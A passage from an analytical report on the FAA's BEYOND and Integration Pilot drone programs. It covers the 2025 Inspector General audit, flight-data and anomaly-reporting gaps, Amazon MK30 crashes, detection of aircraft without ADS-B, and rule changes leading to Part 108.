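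The societal and economic forms, by contrast, were estimated to take all participants combined only 88 hours a year. That estimate was probably too low, since the form for the period before drones was 52 pages long, although each team presumably completed only the pages for its own kind of work. Even if the true figure was several times higher, saving time is a weak explanation for dropping these forms.

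The flight data also became less detailed. Participants had previously submitted information such as the date, time and coordinates of flights. According to the 2024 version of FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, the agency's exemption and rulemaking staff agreed that monthly totals were enough. GAO had suggested in 2020 that the FAA compare risk between drone models and between day and night flights. The FAA can still make the first comparison with monthly totals, but not the second, because it no longer knows how many uneventful flights took place during the day and how many at night.

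In the same filing, the FAA said it expected one data analyst to spend about half of each year on the flight and anomaly reports, and seven project managers and two contract analysts to spend at most a tenth of their time each. Together, that is less than the work of one and a half full-time employees. The agency also told the budget office that it would not publish the results.

### Replacing the observer

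The teams tried several ways of flying without observers. In Reno, Iris Automation put a detect-and-avoid system on the drone and relied on it alone to detect other aircraft. On March 2, 2022, the company flew 107 miles in a day over empty country south of the city, a distance it chose as a reference to Part 107. A month later, the FAA approved a second system, which monitors a fixed area from the ground.

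The FAA then accepted the same equipment elsewhere. In March 2023 it approved the ground system for police drones in Pearland, and that June it let another company use the onboard system to patrol a pipeline near Pittsburgh's international airport. This is some of the clearest evidence from BEYOND that an approval in one place could help an operator in another, although each operator still needed its own approval.

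Other teams flew where crewed aircraft rarely go. Helicopter pilots keep well away from transmission towers, so a drone that stays close to a tower is unlikely to meet a helicopter. The FAA calls this shielding. In Kansas, the utility Evergy obtained a statewide waiver in July 2022 to fly BVLOS along its transmission lines, provided it stayed below 300 feet, in sparsely populated areas and out of controlled airspace. Virginia's partner Dominion Energy received a waiver covering more than 40 power stations in seven states. The company used a Skydio drone whose obstacle avoidance let it fly safely near structures.

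Shielding suits inspection companies because the structure they inspect also protects the drone. It doesn't help a drone carrying a package across several miles of open country. For that kind of flight, the Choctaw Nation combined ground radar with a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. The Nation obtained its first waiver to fly without observers in January 2023, and by October it was making round trips of more than 28 miles. It planned to carry test samples between its clinics along a corridor to the Texas border.

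North Dakota built Vantis, a network that many operators could share, with radar, antennas and a control center in Grand Forks. It lets a company see the surrounding air traffic without installing its own equipment along every route. The FAA recognized Vantis as a service provider in September 2023, in an exemption for the drone company uAvionix. A shared network spreads the cost of detection, which had been an obstacle in the pilot, but someone has to build it before the flights that would justify it can begin.

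FedEx's progress at Memphis International Airport shows how long these steps took. In March 2022 the FAA gave the company a waiver to fly BVLOS, with observers, at a site away from the airport. In October it flew the same way at the airport itself. It first flew there without observers in August 2023, and by February 2024 it had completed eight such flights, apparently the FAA's monthly target. This was almost two years after the first waiver, even though FedEx is a large company and was working with the airport authority on a single site.

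By early 2023, the FAA was also granting waivers for places it had not examined individually. In February, Spright, a partner of the Kansas team, received one for inspecting utilities without observers in uncontrolled airspace anywhere in the country. In March, a member of North Carolina's team received nationwide permission for BVLOS flights over sparsely populated areas. None of the pilot's teams had produced a safety case that general. The new waivers could be that broad because they excluded busy airspace and, in the North Carolina case, more densely populated areas.

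### The 2025 audit

Over the four years the FAA now calls Phase 1, the teams made 70,563 flights, more than three times as many as in the pilot. Of these, 48,383 (69 percent) were BVLOS.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General examined how many of those flights had met the program's larger aim, and published the results on June 30, 2025. At the audit's earlier cut-off, BEYOND had logged a little over 66,000 flights, more than 44,000 of them BVLOS. McNabb (2025), in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, reported that operators had flown fewer than 763 of the BVLOS flights, about 2 percent, without a visual observer. The companies that worked directly with the FAA had made 85,753 flights, 94 percent of them BVLOS, and the FAA's records showed an observer on every one.

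On a typical BEYOND flight, the pilot could not see the drone, but someone else could. These flights test the drone, its radio link and the operator's procedures. However, they keep the labor cost that the program was supposed to help remove, as several lead participants pointed out to the auditors.

The flights were also unevenly distributed. Two of the eight lead participants accounted for 95 percent of the BVLOS flights, leaving roughly 2,200 for the other six teams over several years. Package delivery probably caused this imbalance, as it had in the pilot, because a delivery company can make more trips in a week than an inspection team makes in months. The FAA therefore had extensive data on a few operations and very little on the rest. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* quotes the auditors' view that a "lack of participant and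 mission variety" had hindered the program's effectiveness.

Together, the eight teams met one of the six operational targets. Three teams partially met the goal of eight flights a month without observers, and only one achieved flight without observers that the auditors considered scalable. All eight blamed technical problems and the lack of drone traffic management services, which let operators share their planned routes and keep their drones apart.

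Half of the lead participants also said that the targets did not fit what they had proposed to do. For example, in March 2022 the Choctaw Nation flew thermal cameras over two controlled burns and found at least three backfires that its forestry service had missed. Controlled burns do not happen often enough to produce eight flights a month, let alone the higher number required later, so a team doing this useful work would miss a target designed for delivery routes or inspections. Poor fit does not fully explain the result, however. Operators such as FedEx and Spright had wanted to fly without observers and had permission to do so, yet the total stayed below 763.

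Staff turnover at the FAA, which had frustrated teams in the pilot, continued during BEYOND. The FAA program manager changed for all but one of the lead participants.

According to the audit, approvals for BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These cannot be waivers, because the FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers, to 134 operators, by October 2024. The agency also approved BVLOS flights through exemptions and air carrier certificates, but drone delivery companies held just six of the certificates. Neither McNabb nor Unmanned Airspace defines an approval. Unmanned Airspace mentions a forecast of more than a million by 2027, which is plausible as a count of flights or missions but hardly as a count of legal permissions. The increase most likely reflects more flying under each permission, so it is not good evidence that permission became twenty times easier to get.

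### Errors in the records

The auditors also checked some of the FAA's data against what operators told them. The FAA had recorded one operator's BVLOS flights as having a visual observer, but the operator said they had none. The FAA and the lead participant disagreed about how many flights another operator had made. In several cases the FAA had filed an operator under the wrong program, an easier mistake to make because some companies took part in more than one.

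The first of these errors affects the audit's best-known number, the 763 flights without observers. If the FAA mislabeled one operator's flights, the true count could be higher, and much higher if that operator flew often. Observers probably did remain the norm, since lead participants complained about still needing them. But the FAA could not say exactly how often anyone had flown without observers, which the program was meant to encourage.

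The FAA entered much of the data by hand, and its checks did not reliably catch mistakes. It also kept BVLOS records in separate offices and programs, with no single place to search all of them. The 2021 forms were meant to solve this problem, but the promises of confidentiality that came with the forms may be part of the cause. Only the program's own staff had direct access to a participant's files. Other FAA offices could generally get the data only on request, after the staff had removed participants' names and any faulty records. Companies had good reason to want this protection, but because of it, an official reviewing a waiver could not simply look up how a similar operation had gone.

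In its January 2023 report, GAO judged the FAA's learning by how well it collected, analyzed, validated, documented, shared and applied lessons. The FAA did best at collecting lessons from the pilot. Two years later, the Inspector General found much the same strengths and weaknesses in BEYOND. The FAA had adopted standard forms and simpler reporting in response to GAO's recommendations, and it shared the data with participants. But it was weak at validating lessons, and it was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules.

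The FAA's rulemaking team had also decided that it no longer needed data on social and economic benefits, even though measuring them was one of BEYOND's stated goals. This makes sense for a team writing safety rules, which needs to know how often a radio link fails more than it needs the fuel cost of a delivery van. But the FAA had also collected the benefits data for other purposes, including discussions with the public. The auditors warned that without data on community engagement, the agency could not know how much people living near drone operations accepted them, or give useful advice to other towns.

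### The FAA's side

The Inspector General also found that the waiver process and the FAA's communication with applicants had "significantly improved" during BEYOND. The average time to certify a drone delivery company as an air carrier had fallen from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024, the FAA for the first time allowed several companies to fly BVLOS in the same airspace, in North Texas, using traffic management services to keep their drones apart. BEYOND's teams had said they lacked these services, so the approval suggests that the obstacle was temporary, at least in places where enough companies want to fly.

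The teams also produced work that other operators could use without joining a program. Virginia Tech developed a test for drones that fly over people, and in December 2021 the FAA accepted it as a way to show compliance with the new rule on such flights. Three drone models had passed by October 2022. North Carolina's team helped complete an environmental assessment of package delivery, which gives companies operating in the areas it covers a much shorter review. Both are closer to the FAA's goal of replacing individual permissions with general rules, though neither counts as a flight without an observer.

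The audit contained seven recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The Inspector General wanted the agency to:

- update the performance targets;
- create a way to add lead participants and replace any that left;
- put all BVLOS flight data in one searchable place;
- show participants how it used their data in making policy, and identify gaps;
- improve the checks on that data and reduce manual work;
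- issue a policy on using social and economic data when it assesses operations;
- start a new, standardized effort to gather community views.

The FAA set itself a deadline of May 31, 2026. It told the auditors that it was acquiring software to transfer and process the flight data automatically, which should prevent some of the copying errors. Someone would still have to ask operators whether they had used an observer.

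The FAA was also slow to carry out GAO's recommendations. One priority recommendation was that the FAA write a complete strategy for integrating drones, with milestones and performance measures. In March 2026, FAA officials told GAO that they had revised the strategy, but the recommendation was still open.

The FAA and its parent department say the flights have already contributed to the rule for routine BVLOS flight. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) credits Phase 1 with operational and safety data that "informed the FAA's upcoming BVLOS rule". In 2024, the FAA told the budget office that it used flight reports to determine how often flights went wrong, assess whether operations could be repeated on a larger scale, and evaluate safety measures.

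These statements are hard to reconcile with the auditors' finding that the data had been of limited use for rulemaking, but they don't directly contradict it. Staff can learn a lot from reading reports and talking to teams without analyzing the full set of records. BEYOND very likely gave the people writing the rule some relevant experience. To show that its flight data determined how strict the rule should be, the FAA would need to identify which requirements rested on which data.

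### Phase 2

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 extended BEYOND to 2029 and told the FAA to consider adding more governments. The FAA says Phase 2 began in 2025 with the existing teams. The FAA's *BEYOND Phase II Tabletop Exercise* (2026) describes an exercise in Memphis where officials, FedEx and the airport authority discussed how drones might fly over the active parts of an airport and which FAA procedures would have to change. FedEx had spent Phase 1 working toward flights across the airport. Flying above active runways and taxiways would bring its drones much closer to crewed aircraft.

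On August 27, 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it would double the program by choosing up to eight new lead participants. State, local, tribal and territorial governments had two weeks to apply; avi-go's *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2* gives the closing date as September 10. Such a short window favored governments that already had a plan and a company to work with, although the auditors had wanted the program to reach a wider range of places and missions.

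Phase 2 covers harder settings than most of those in Phase 1. The department listed public safety missions, flights at airports and in other complex airspace, and the remaining problems of BVLOS flight. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) adds flights across borders. Many earlier waivers kept drones in uncontrolled airspace, away from people and other aircraft, so evidence from busier places would fill a gap.

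Adding the new participants partly meets the auditors' second recommendation. But selecting eight teams at once is not the same as having a standing way to replace those that leave, and it may not add much variety. If two teams again make nearly all the flights, the FAA could still learn mainly about two operations, even with sixteen lead participants. The agency also appears to be changing its performance targets. A computer-generated summary of Daleo's article mentions modified metrics but gives no details.

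There is less sign of the other fixes. The department made its announcement three months after the FAA's own deadline for completing all seven, but did not mention the audit, a shared database or a new effort to gather community views. The FAA listed the semi-annual report among its planned forms in a Federal Register notice (2024), but dropped it two months later. It then promised to write new narrative reports for the expanded program and submit them to the budget office for approval when ready.

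## Accidents, anomalies and what had to be reported

In its final report on the Integration Pilot Program, the FAA stated that no drone operation "caused any incidents that resulted in injury to people or property damage". That is a good result for more than 21,000 flights, some of them over crowds and city streets, but the statement covers only harm. It would still be true if a drone had lost its radio link and come down in an empty field. It would probably also be true if a drone had been wrecked in a crash, because the FAA's accident-reporting rule excludes damage to the drone itself. The agency charted the program's monthly flights and flight hours but gave no matching count of crashes, lost links or emergency landings.

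The FAA has made no such statement about BEYOND. It also appears to have published no count of the program's accidents or anomalies, and it said it would not publish the results of its reporting forms. Outsiders cannot tell, then, whether BEYOND's 70,563 Phase 1 flights were as free of harm as those in the pilot program, but they can look at what operators had to report and at accidents elsewhere that became public.

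### Three layers of reporting

| Layer | What triggers it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Accident report | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone | The FAA, within ten days |
| Federal investigation | An accident as federal regulations define it, or a lesser event that investigators choose to examine | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which publishes its findings |
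| Flight Anomaly Report | A less serious event on a flight in BEYOND or the Partnership for Safety Plan | The FAA staff who run the two programs |

The first layer of reporting is a legal duty. An operator must report an accident that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, based on the cost of repair or replacement, whichever is lower. Losing an expensive drone does not by itself require this report, and neither does a near miss with a helicopter.

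The second layer belongs to the NTSB, an independent agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. In 2021, the definitions accompanying the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report* described a drone accident as an event that caused a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone weighing at least 300 pounds. Serious injuries included damage to an internal organ, hospital stays of more than 48 hours, and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. A small drone weighs less than 55 pounds, so its crash counted as an accident only if it killed or seriously injured someone. The NTSB has since amended the definition. It also separately lists serious incidents, such as a collision in flight, a drone that flies out of its pilot's control, or more than $25,000 of damage to other objects.

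This layer works best when the harm is obvious. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a December 2024 light show in Orlando where drones lost control and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. NTSB officials said in October 2024 that there had been 37 drone investigations in the United States since 2006, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). About two investigations a year are far too few to show how often drones malfunction.

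### The Flight Anomaly Report

The FAA designed the third layer to record smaller events. After a flight that went wrong, a participant chose from 13 types of anomaly. Some concerned the drone's path, such as crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary programmed into the drone) or landing outside the planned area. Others were failures of a component, the control station, a parachute or the system that releases a package. The list also included loss of satellite navigation, the control link or contact between crew members.

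Each choice led to its own page of questions, and the whole form had about 60. For lost navigation, the operator gave the drone's last known position, how long the loss lasted and what the drone did next. If the flight termination system, which ends a flight in an emergency, failed to deploy, the operator reported any known cause and what it had done to prevent a repeat. The operator also rated the severity of the event. The FAA estimated that each report would take an hour.

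The agency promised not to use the data "in a punitive fashion" against participants. It would look for trends across many reports, not evaluate individuals. Such promises are common in aviation because a regulator learns little from mistakes that people hide. This one probably helped, but a company that hopes for wider permission still has a reason not to disclose how often its drones lose their link.

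Even an honest operator could have trouble deciding what to report. The FAA defined an anomaly as something less than an accident, an incident or an "occurrence". It then defined an occurrence as any abnormal event other than an accident or incident, such as an aircraft turning back. Taken literally, these definitions leave almost nothing to count as an anomaly. Operators presumably ignored them and chose whichever category seemed to fit, but two companies could easily have classified the same event differently.

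The form's treatment of lost links causes a similar problem. A lost link counted only if it lasted long enough to trigger a safety response, and the delay before that response differs between drones. If one drone turns for home after five seconds without a signal and another after thirty, the first will generate more reports under equally poor reception, even though its settings may be more cautious.

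Close encounters with other aircraft had no reporting category of their own. An operator could enter one under "other", but only if it had prompted some response, so an encounter went unreported if nobody noticed the other aircraft.

The FAA did not name anyone on the form to check that participants had reported every anomaly. Staff could compare a company's anomaly reports with the interventions in its monthly flight reports, but the same company wrote both. The drone's flight log would be a better check, but the form has no place to attach one. The Inspector General's 2025 audit found that the FAA had trouble keeping even its flight counts accurate, which gives little reason for confidence in the anomaly reports.

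NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers, and it advises users of the data to treat the number of reports as the minimum number of events. Participants in BEYOND had to file anomaly reports, but the same advice applies to those reports as long as nobody outside the company can tell which events went unreported.

### Two pairs of crashes

The best-documented recent delivery drone accidents are Amazon's. Its MK30 has six propellers and carries packages of up to five pounds. Federal investigators do not describe any of the flights below as part of BEYOND, and the flights took place in states where Phase 1 had no lead participant. Public accounts do not make clear whether Amazon belonged to the Partnership for Safety Plan.

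On December 16, 2024, Amazon was testing the MK30 at Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet, cut power to its propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same from 183 feet, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025). Nobody was hurt. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding, which blamed an incorrect altitude reading that came from a recent software update.

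The software had apparently registered the drones as being on the ground. Bloomberg, as cited in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, reported that Amazon had removed the metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing on earlier models. Bloomberg also said rain had made the sensor readings worse, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

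These were test flights under the general flight rules, Part 91. They took place at a range where the FAA had assessed Amazon's test deliveries before renewing the company's exemptions (FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022)). Amazon paused its commercial deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. It gave a different reason for the pause, saying dust in Arizona might be interfering with the drones' altitude sensors.

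A test range is the right place to discover a fault like this. Amazon deliberately creates hazards in some of its tests there. In February 2025, employees tested an MK30's emergency landing system by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30, and the flight ended in a collision (NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025)). Counting such crashes with those on delivery routes would make the routes look more dangerous than they are.

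The second pair of crashes happened on October 1, 2025, when two MK30s flew into the same construction crane on a delivery route in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the agency's records, Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they finished at about 6:58 and saw nothing in the way. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, with its boom reaching almost 200 feet, about the height of the planned route. The first drone hit it at 9:49. A separate entry in NTSB Reports (2025) puts the second drone's crash at about 9:58, so no one had kept it away after the first crash.

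Both drones suffered substantial damage and a battery caught fire. Inspectors found paint on the crane but no structural damage. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* (Particle.news) cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation. Under the FAA's ten-day thresholds alone, the crash of two aircraft in a commercial district might not have counted as a reportable accident, which affects how to read any official statement that a program caused no harm.

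Amazon was flying under air carrier rules and an FAA exemption. It stopped deliveries in the area the next day and planned to resume them the day after that (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). According to Particle.news, the company found no fault in its systems and added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If the drones did work as designed, the design relied on no crane being raised between morning and midday. Extra inspections shorten the time a newly raised crane can go unnoticed, but a drone that could detect cranes itself would eliminate that gap.

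In both Pendleton and Tolleson, a problem shared by two drones brought them down within minutes. Operators can copy software and procedures across a whole fleet, so one mistake can affect every drone that uses them.

### Two cables, a year apart

On November 18, 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. The collision damaged its propellers, but it made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone searches for a clear place to land. Amazon reported the event itself, apologized to the customer and paid for the repair. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not, telling FLYING that it considered this a "non-action event".

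An MK30 hit another cable on November 20, 2026, in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after delivering a bottle of shampoo. The customer, who had watched the drone hover below the wire, recalled, "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). This time the drone lost a propeller, landed on the roof of a neighbor's garage or shed and became entangled in power lines. The electric company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*). Amazon said nobody was hurt.

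The flight presumably had the same kind of permission as the one in Arizona, although the press reports do not specify it. The FAA is investigating, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the NTSB is too. Neither agency has announced a cause or a change to the rules for such flights.

The Waco accident caused little damage and showed that an MK30 could fly up into a cable it had failed to detect or avoid. Anomaly reporting exists to collect warnings like this. Any changes Amazon or the FAA made afterwards did not prevent a very similar accident a year later. Overhead cables are common in American suburbs, so delivery drones will face this hazard in most new markets.

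### Aircraft that don't broadcast their position

None of these accidents involved a crewed aircraft, but pilots' groups treated Tolleson as a warning. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) told the FAA in comments on Part 108, the proposed BVLOS rule, that two drones hitting the same obstacle suggested "a systemic problem".

Crewed-aviation groups worry most about aircraft that do not send out ADS-B position signals. Outside certain airspace, federal rules do not require these signals from gliders, balloons, crop dusters or some helicopters. Police and military crews can sometimes switch theirs off. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for BVLOS flight, and GAO found that most relied on ADS-B receivers, which cannot detect an aircraft that is not transmitting.

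The pilots' groups therefore want drones to carry a receiver and use a second kind of sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or a ground radar. Drone companies told GAO that receivers already work well, detecting broadcasting aircraft a few miles away and showing their speed. They said extra equipment would make a drone heavier, and so more dangerous if it hit something. The other sensors also have weaknesses, since cameras confuse birds with aircraft, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range.

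Transportation Department officials agreed with the pilots on the technical question, telling GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft. Hills can block the signal at low altitude, and jamming can disrupt the GPS data it depends on. The dispute continued in 2026, when *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) reported that some drone companies also objected to Part 108. Agricultural pilots were especially concerned that Part 108 could make them give way to drones they could not see, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*.

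It is harder to establish how often drones endanger other aircraft. In a survey by the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting businesses, 20 percent of operators of crewed aircraft reported an unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025 (Vegetable Growers News (2026)). A crop duster may fly ten feet above a field at 140 miles per hour, so its pilot has almost no chance of spotting a drone in time. The danger is therefore credible, and pilots may also miss some encounters. But the association has a stake in the issue, and the number of encounters per flight can't be calculated from the share of operators who reported one. The survey also does not separate companies with FAA waivers from hobbyists or farmers flying their own drones.

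Pilots' sightings raise similar doubts. By 2018 the FAA had received more than 6,000 reports of drones, often near crewed aircraft or airports, but it could not verify that most of them involved a drone (AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*).

Drone operators can cite a record of few collisions. NTSB officials told GAO that only five of the 37 investigations had found a midair collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft. Zipline and Wing have together made more than two million deliveries worldwide, according to FLYING.

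The individual collisions also give the delivery companies some support. In 2017, a drone hit an Army helicopter near New York. The drone's pilot, 2.5 miles away, had deliberately flown it out of sight in airspace temporarily closed to drones (Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*). The NTSB also reported that a drone and a helicopter collided in California in 2020 while both were filming an off-road race, causing minor damage to the helicopter's windscreen.

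The third case was more serious. On December 30, 2023, a contractor's drone was working above a construction site in Daytona Beach, Florida, when it struck the main rotor of a helicopter coming in to land. The helicopter was substantially damaged, but the three people aboard were unhurt. The contractor was flying under Part 107, and the construction company had obtained an FAA authorization for him to fly in controlled airspace. The authorization limited him to 150 feet and required a call to the airport tower at least 15 minutes before the flight. He flew at 180 feet and did not call. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives his failure to keep within those limits as the probable cause.

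The FAA's conditions were sensible, but they could not protect anyone when the drone pilot did not know about them. Commercial UAV News' *The Challenges of Investigating Mid-Air Collisions Between Drones and Traditional Piloted Aircraft* reports that he had not read the authorization, and that neither the construction company nor the firm that hired him had briefed him on it. The manufacturer had also unlocked the drone to fly above the permitted height. The article partly blames the helicopter pilot too, for flying low through an area covered by a published warning. The NTSB's report does not mention any changes by the FAA or the companies afterwards.

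These three collisions involved small consumer drones, and the two with a published cause resulted from pilots breaking rules. The collisions provide little evidence about whether a company drone with an ADS-B receiver would detect a crop duster that isn't transmitting. The companies' better record doesn't show this either, because almost all BVLOS flights in BEYOND had a visual observer, and many waivers kept drones away from busy airspace. The worldwide delivery total also includes flights in countries with different rules and traffic.

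Few collisions have been recorded, as the operators say, but the pilots' groups are right that receivers miss aircraft that aren't broadcasting. Measuring how dangerous this gap is would require counting how often drones come near such aircraft and how often another sensor or an observer detects them. The FAA has collected much of this information through its monthly flight report since October 2024 but has not released the counts.

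## Rules that changed, 2019 to 2026

The FAA ran both pilot programs to help it write rules, and it changed how it regulates drones several times while they were under way. In 2019 it certified two drone delivery companies as air carriers and adopted a new procedure for assessing risk. It relaxed Part 107 in 2021, approved the design of a delivery drone in 2022, and issued exemptions for BVLOS flight in 2023. Part 108, proposed in 2025, would be a larger change than any of these.

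A rule that follows a pilot program may not be a result of it. During the same years, the FAA was taking advice from an industry committee, running a separate program on drone traffic management, and working to deadlines from Congress and the White House. The dates make it unlikely that the pilot programs influenced some of the rule changes, and the FAA's own explanations support their influence on some of the others.

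### Two delivery companies become air carriers

The first two air carrier certificates for drone delivery went to Wing, a partner of the Virginia team, and UPS Flight Forward, which flew for the North Carolina team. The FAA lists both certificates among the achievements of the Integration Pilot Program. The claim is credible because the agency worked on the certificates with the two teams, and the companies then used them for deliveries within the program. UPS Flight Forward also became the first drone delivery company with FAA permission to carry hazardous materials.

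The FAA used exemptions to fit the companies into its existing rules for small airlines, without changing any regulation. The program therefore set a precedent, but other companies could follow it only by going through certification themselves.

Because Wing already held a certificate, it could make more than five times as many deliveries in Christiansburg when Virginia asked residents to stay at home in 2020. The Inspector General found in 2025 that later applicants also got through certification much faster. The FAA's experience with the early applications probably explains part of the improvement. Still, the FAA conceded in its final report on the pilot that many companies saw the process as extremely complex.

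### A procedure for assessing risk

FAA Order 8040.6, issued in 2019, sets out how agency staff should assess the safety of a proposed drone operation. These assessments generally start with a list of hazards. Staff estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it could do, then decide whether the operator's precautions reduce the risk enough.

According to the FAA, the Integration Pilot Program helped it develop the order, and staff tried out the new process on the teams' operations. The dates are consistent with this, since the FAA had chosen the teams in 2018, and so are the teams' requests. FedEx, for example, wanted to fly over several parts of the Memphis airport, and the FAA decided that a panel had to assess the risks. The FAA expected the panel's results to help it write a checklist for other airports and air traffic managers who received similar requests.

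A program can have this sort of influence without thousands of flights if a team proposes something difficult enough to show officials where their procedure works and where it doesn't. But the evidence here is the FAA's own claim, and the agency's summary does not identify any part of the order that changed because of the teams. The order also did little to help applicants, who told GAO years later that they still did not know what the FAA would accept.

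### Night flights and flights over people

On January 15, 2021, the FAA amended Part 107 to let pilots fly at night and over people without a waiver, subject to conditions. This is the most important change to the small-drone rule since 2016. It came less than three months after the Integration Pilot Program ended, but the timing alone does not show that the program led to the change.

The dates suggest that the pilot did not lead to the change in Part 107. The FAA proposed the change in February 2019, only nine months after it chose the teams, so it must have worked out the main ideas before they had flown much. In its final report on the pilot, published six months after the final rule, the FAA mentions the new rule in a footnote explaining that the text describes the older version. Its summary of the program's achievements includes the risk-assessment order and several other policies but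 leaves this rule out. The FAA would probably have listed the rule there if it could have credited the pilot with it.

The teams may still have had some effect on the final version, since they flew at night and over crowds while the FAA was considering it, and officials presumably noticed that nobody got hurt. But operators outside the program could also get waivers for such flights, so the FAA did not depend on the teams for experience. The teams' clearest contribution was Virginia Tech's test for drones that fly over people, which came afterwards.

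### The first certified delivery drone

In 2022, the FAA approved the design of Matternet's M2 drone. The company's aircraft had made the pilot program's hospital deliveries in Raleigh.

The FAA says the program advanced type certification for small drones and that the teams supplied data for its policy on durability and reliability testing, in which a manufacturer flies a drone many times to show that it seldom fails. This is plausible because the policy was still taking shape during the pilot. The FAA announced in September 2020, a month before the pilot ended, that it would take applications for some drones.

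It is less clear how much the hospital flights helped the M2 itself. They probably let Matternet find and fix problems before formal testing. But a short, fixed route exposes a drone to a narrow range of conditions, and the FAA evaluates a design over a much wider range.

Part 108 would make much of this work unnecessary for drones flown beyond visual line of sight. Manufacturers would no longer need a traditional airworthiness approval, and delivery companies would have a permit or certificate written for drone operators instead of the one written for small airlines. The two changes most closely linked to the first pilot would then have served mainly as temporary arrangements.

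### Exemptions for flight beyond visual line of sight

A timeline in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) marks 2023 as the year of the BVLOS exemptions. BEYOND's influence is visible in at least one of them, because the exemption uAvionix received in September 2023 recognized Vantis, the shared detection network that North Dakota's team had built. Other recipients may also have benefited from working with the FAA in a partnership program, but their membership does not show that the program's data persuaded the agency.

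The FAA still had basic questions about BVLOS flight. In May 2023 it asked the public how drones should avoid each other, according to GAO. One idea was to adapt the collision-avoidance system that airliners use and add some form of communication between drones. The FAA asked which form would work best, whether to require it, and whether this approach would reduce the risk enough. More than five years after President Trump ordered the first pilot program, the agency had not gotten answers from the flights that it was ready to put into a rule.

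The exemptions required operators to send flight reports to the FAA, as did certain waivers and certificates. By the time the FAA wrote Part 108, BEYOND was therefore one of several sources of data on BVLOS flights.

### Managing drone traffic in North Texas

Drone traffic management is meant to keep drones from getting close to each other, while detect and avoid deals with an aircraft that is already close. The FAA sets the rules, and private companies called service suppliers help operators share their planned routes and resolve conflicts before takeoff. Air traffic controllers do not direct the individual flights.

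The FAA tested this idea in the Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Pilot Program, which was separate from the Integration Pilot Program. The FAA later wrote a plan for introducing such services, as the 2018 reauthorization law required. The plan covers lessons from the UTM pilot, performance standards, and how the agency would approve services and withdraw approval.

The FAA then created a Near-Term Approval Process so that suppliers would not have to wait for a full set of regulations. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency accepted its first supplier under this process in May 2024. Two months later, the FAA relied on the same process when it authorized several companies to fly BVLOS in shared airspace over North Texas.

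The Texas flights are commercial operations as well as a test. On a visit to the area, GAO's auditors saw companies operating, often under waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight, and collecting data for the FAA and NASA. The suppliers compare routes in advance. Transportation Department officials told GAO that another important function is conformance monitoring, or checking that each drone stays inside the space reserved for it.

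North Texas is the best-documented case of a program shaping Part 108. GAO reports that the FAA, in its proposal, said it had learned from data and observation there that industry can effectively govern many aspects of setting up and running a traffic-management system. The agency credits the companies' commitment to a common technical standard, which lets their systems exchange information. It then proposed a companion regulation, Part 146, under which it would approve and oversee the suppliers and require them to meet industry standards.

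In *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron, who runs traffic management at Wing, told Unmanned Airspace that Part 146 draws on the governance and services used in North Texas. Wing has a commercial interest in a rule that resembles its existing system, but on this point its account matches the FAA's.

North Texas was useful because the FAA could write the arrangement it tested there into a rule. The main weakness of the evidence is that the companies had volunteered. They needed each other's cooperation to fly, and they knew the FAA was watching. A supplier that joins later because the law requires it may be less willing to share information with competitors, and airspace disputes will be harder to settle informally among many more companies.

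### How Part 108 reached the proposal stage

Work on a general BVLOS rule began in 2021. That June, the FAA sought advice from the UAS BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which included aviation groups, drone companies and public interest groups. The committee's *Final Report* is dated March 10, 2022.

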